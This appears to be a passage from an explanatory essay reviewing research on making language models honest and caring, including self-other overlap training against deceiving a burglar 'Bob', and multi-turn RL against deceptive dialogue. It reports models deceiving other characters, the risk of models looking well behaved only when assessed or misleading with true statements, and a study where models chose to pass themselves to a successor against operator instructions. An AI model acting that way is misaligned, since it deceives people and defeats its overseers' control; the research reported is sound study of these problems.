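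Some researchers have tried to change how a model treats people instead of how it sounds. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana et al., 2024) builds on brain research showing that unusually altruistic people have more overlap between their responses to their own pain and to other people's, while people with psychopathic traits have less. The researchers wondered whether increasing a similar overlap inside a model would make it more honest.

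The researchers gave the model pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. In one, the model wants to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity for both prompts, then adjusted the model to make the two patterns of activity more alike. They measured the difference by subtracting one pattern's numbers from the other's, squaring the results and averaging them. If the model processes Bob's question as though it were its own, it should give Bob the answer it would give itself.

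The test was a longer version of the story, in which the model's character also wants the valuable item and knows which room holds it. Sending Bob to the other room counted as deception. The table shows how often three models deceived Bob, and what the trained models did in two new stories, one about a treasure hunt and one about an escape room. Before training, all three models deceived the other character almost every time in the new stories.

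| Model | Before training | Told to be honest | After training | Treasure hunt, after training | Escape room, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% | 0.5% |

The training greatly reduced deception, while telling the models to be honest made almost no difference. The effect carried over to the new stories in the two larger models, but it failed completely in the treasure hunt in the smallest. The models could still tell themselves apart from Bob, since they nearly always answered correctly when asked where he thought an object was. The training also barely affected scores on a test of general ability. The method also reduced deception in simple simulated agents, where one agent could lure another to a false target.

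It is less clear that the models had learned honesty, let alone concern. In the burglar story, the honest answer was always to name the room with the valuable item, and the training pushed the models towards the answer a thief would give himself. A model that had only learned to tell people where to find what they want would get the same score, and it would help Bob commit a burglary. A better test of concern would include someone an honest answer would hurt, such as a woman whose violent ex-husband asks the model where she lives.

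The internal evidence is also weaker for Gemma than for the other two models. The researchers found no increase in overlap in the first type of layer they checked, but found one in another type. Gemma did become less deceptive, but the need for a second search makes it harder to be sure that overlap was the reason. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) makes the related criticism that the method relies mainly on intuition and on correctly identifying which internal activity represents the model and which represents someone else.

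Wyrick looked for overlap that develops without such direct adjustment. Small networks learned to play a game called Frog and Toad, in which a player can help another in distress. In mid-sized networks, some units responded both to a player's own distress and to the other player's, and these units were involved in helping. But Wyrick designed the game to encourage cooperation, so the helping and the overlap may both have come from the training. A researcher could test whether overlap causes helping by switching off the shared units in a network that helps and seeing whether the helping stops.

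### Training on principles and self-descriptions

Developers can also tell a model what they want it to value. Wyrick describes a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written set of principles, then trains on feedback from an AI that applies the same principles. Carauleanu and colleagues point out that such methods often do not distinguish well between truthfulness (saying what is true) and honesty (saying what one believes). A model can honestly repeat a common mistake, or say only true things while concealing what it has worked out.

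This matters when developers decide what to penalise. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) reports a method that rewards models for avoiding deception over a whole conversation, and compares several ways of measuring deception. The number of falsehoods had a correlation of 0.61 with people's ratings of deception, compared with 0.79 for a measure based on how far the listener's beliefs went wrong. If developers penalised only false statements, a model could learn to mislead people with true statements.

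Good behaviour in treatment was a poor predictor of how sex offenders in an Ontario prison behaved later. A language model can likewise learn to look well behaved when it is assessed without behaving that way elsewhere.

Training a model on statements can also change how it acts in situations the statements never mention. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports on models trained only on descriptions of what they were, with no examples of how to behave. Some learned to identify with something that can exist in many copies at once. In later tests, they protected it, treated any single copy as dispensable, and chose to pass it on to a successor model against their operator's instructions. Models that learned to identify with a single running copy never chose to replicate themselves.

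The training didn't try to teach concern for others, so it can't show whether a model would become kinder by reading about kindness. But it suggests that developers might influence a model's choices by explaining to the model what it is, possibly in ways they didn't intend. The models chose from a fixed set of answers to invented situations, and another model scored their responses, so the tests measured what the models said they would do. The researchers ran the training only once, with a small set of examples, and didn't test whether the effects would survive further training.
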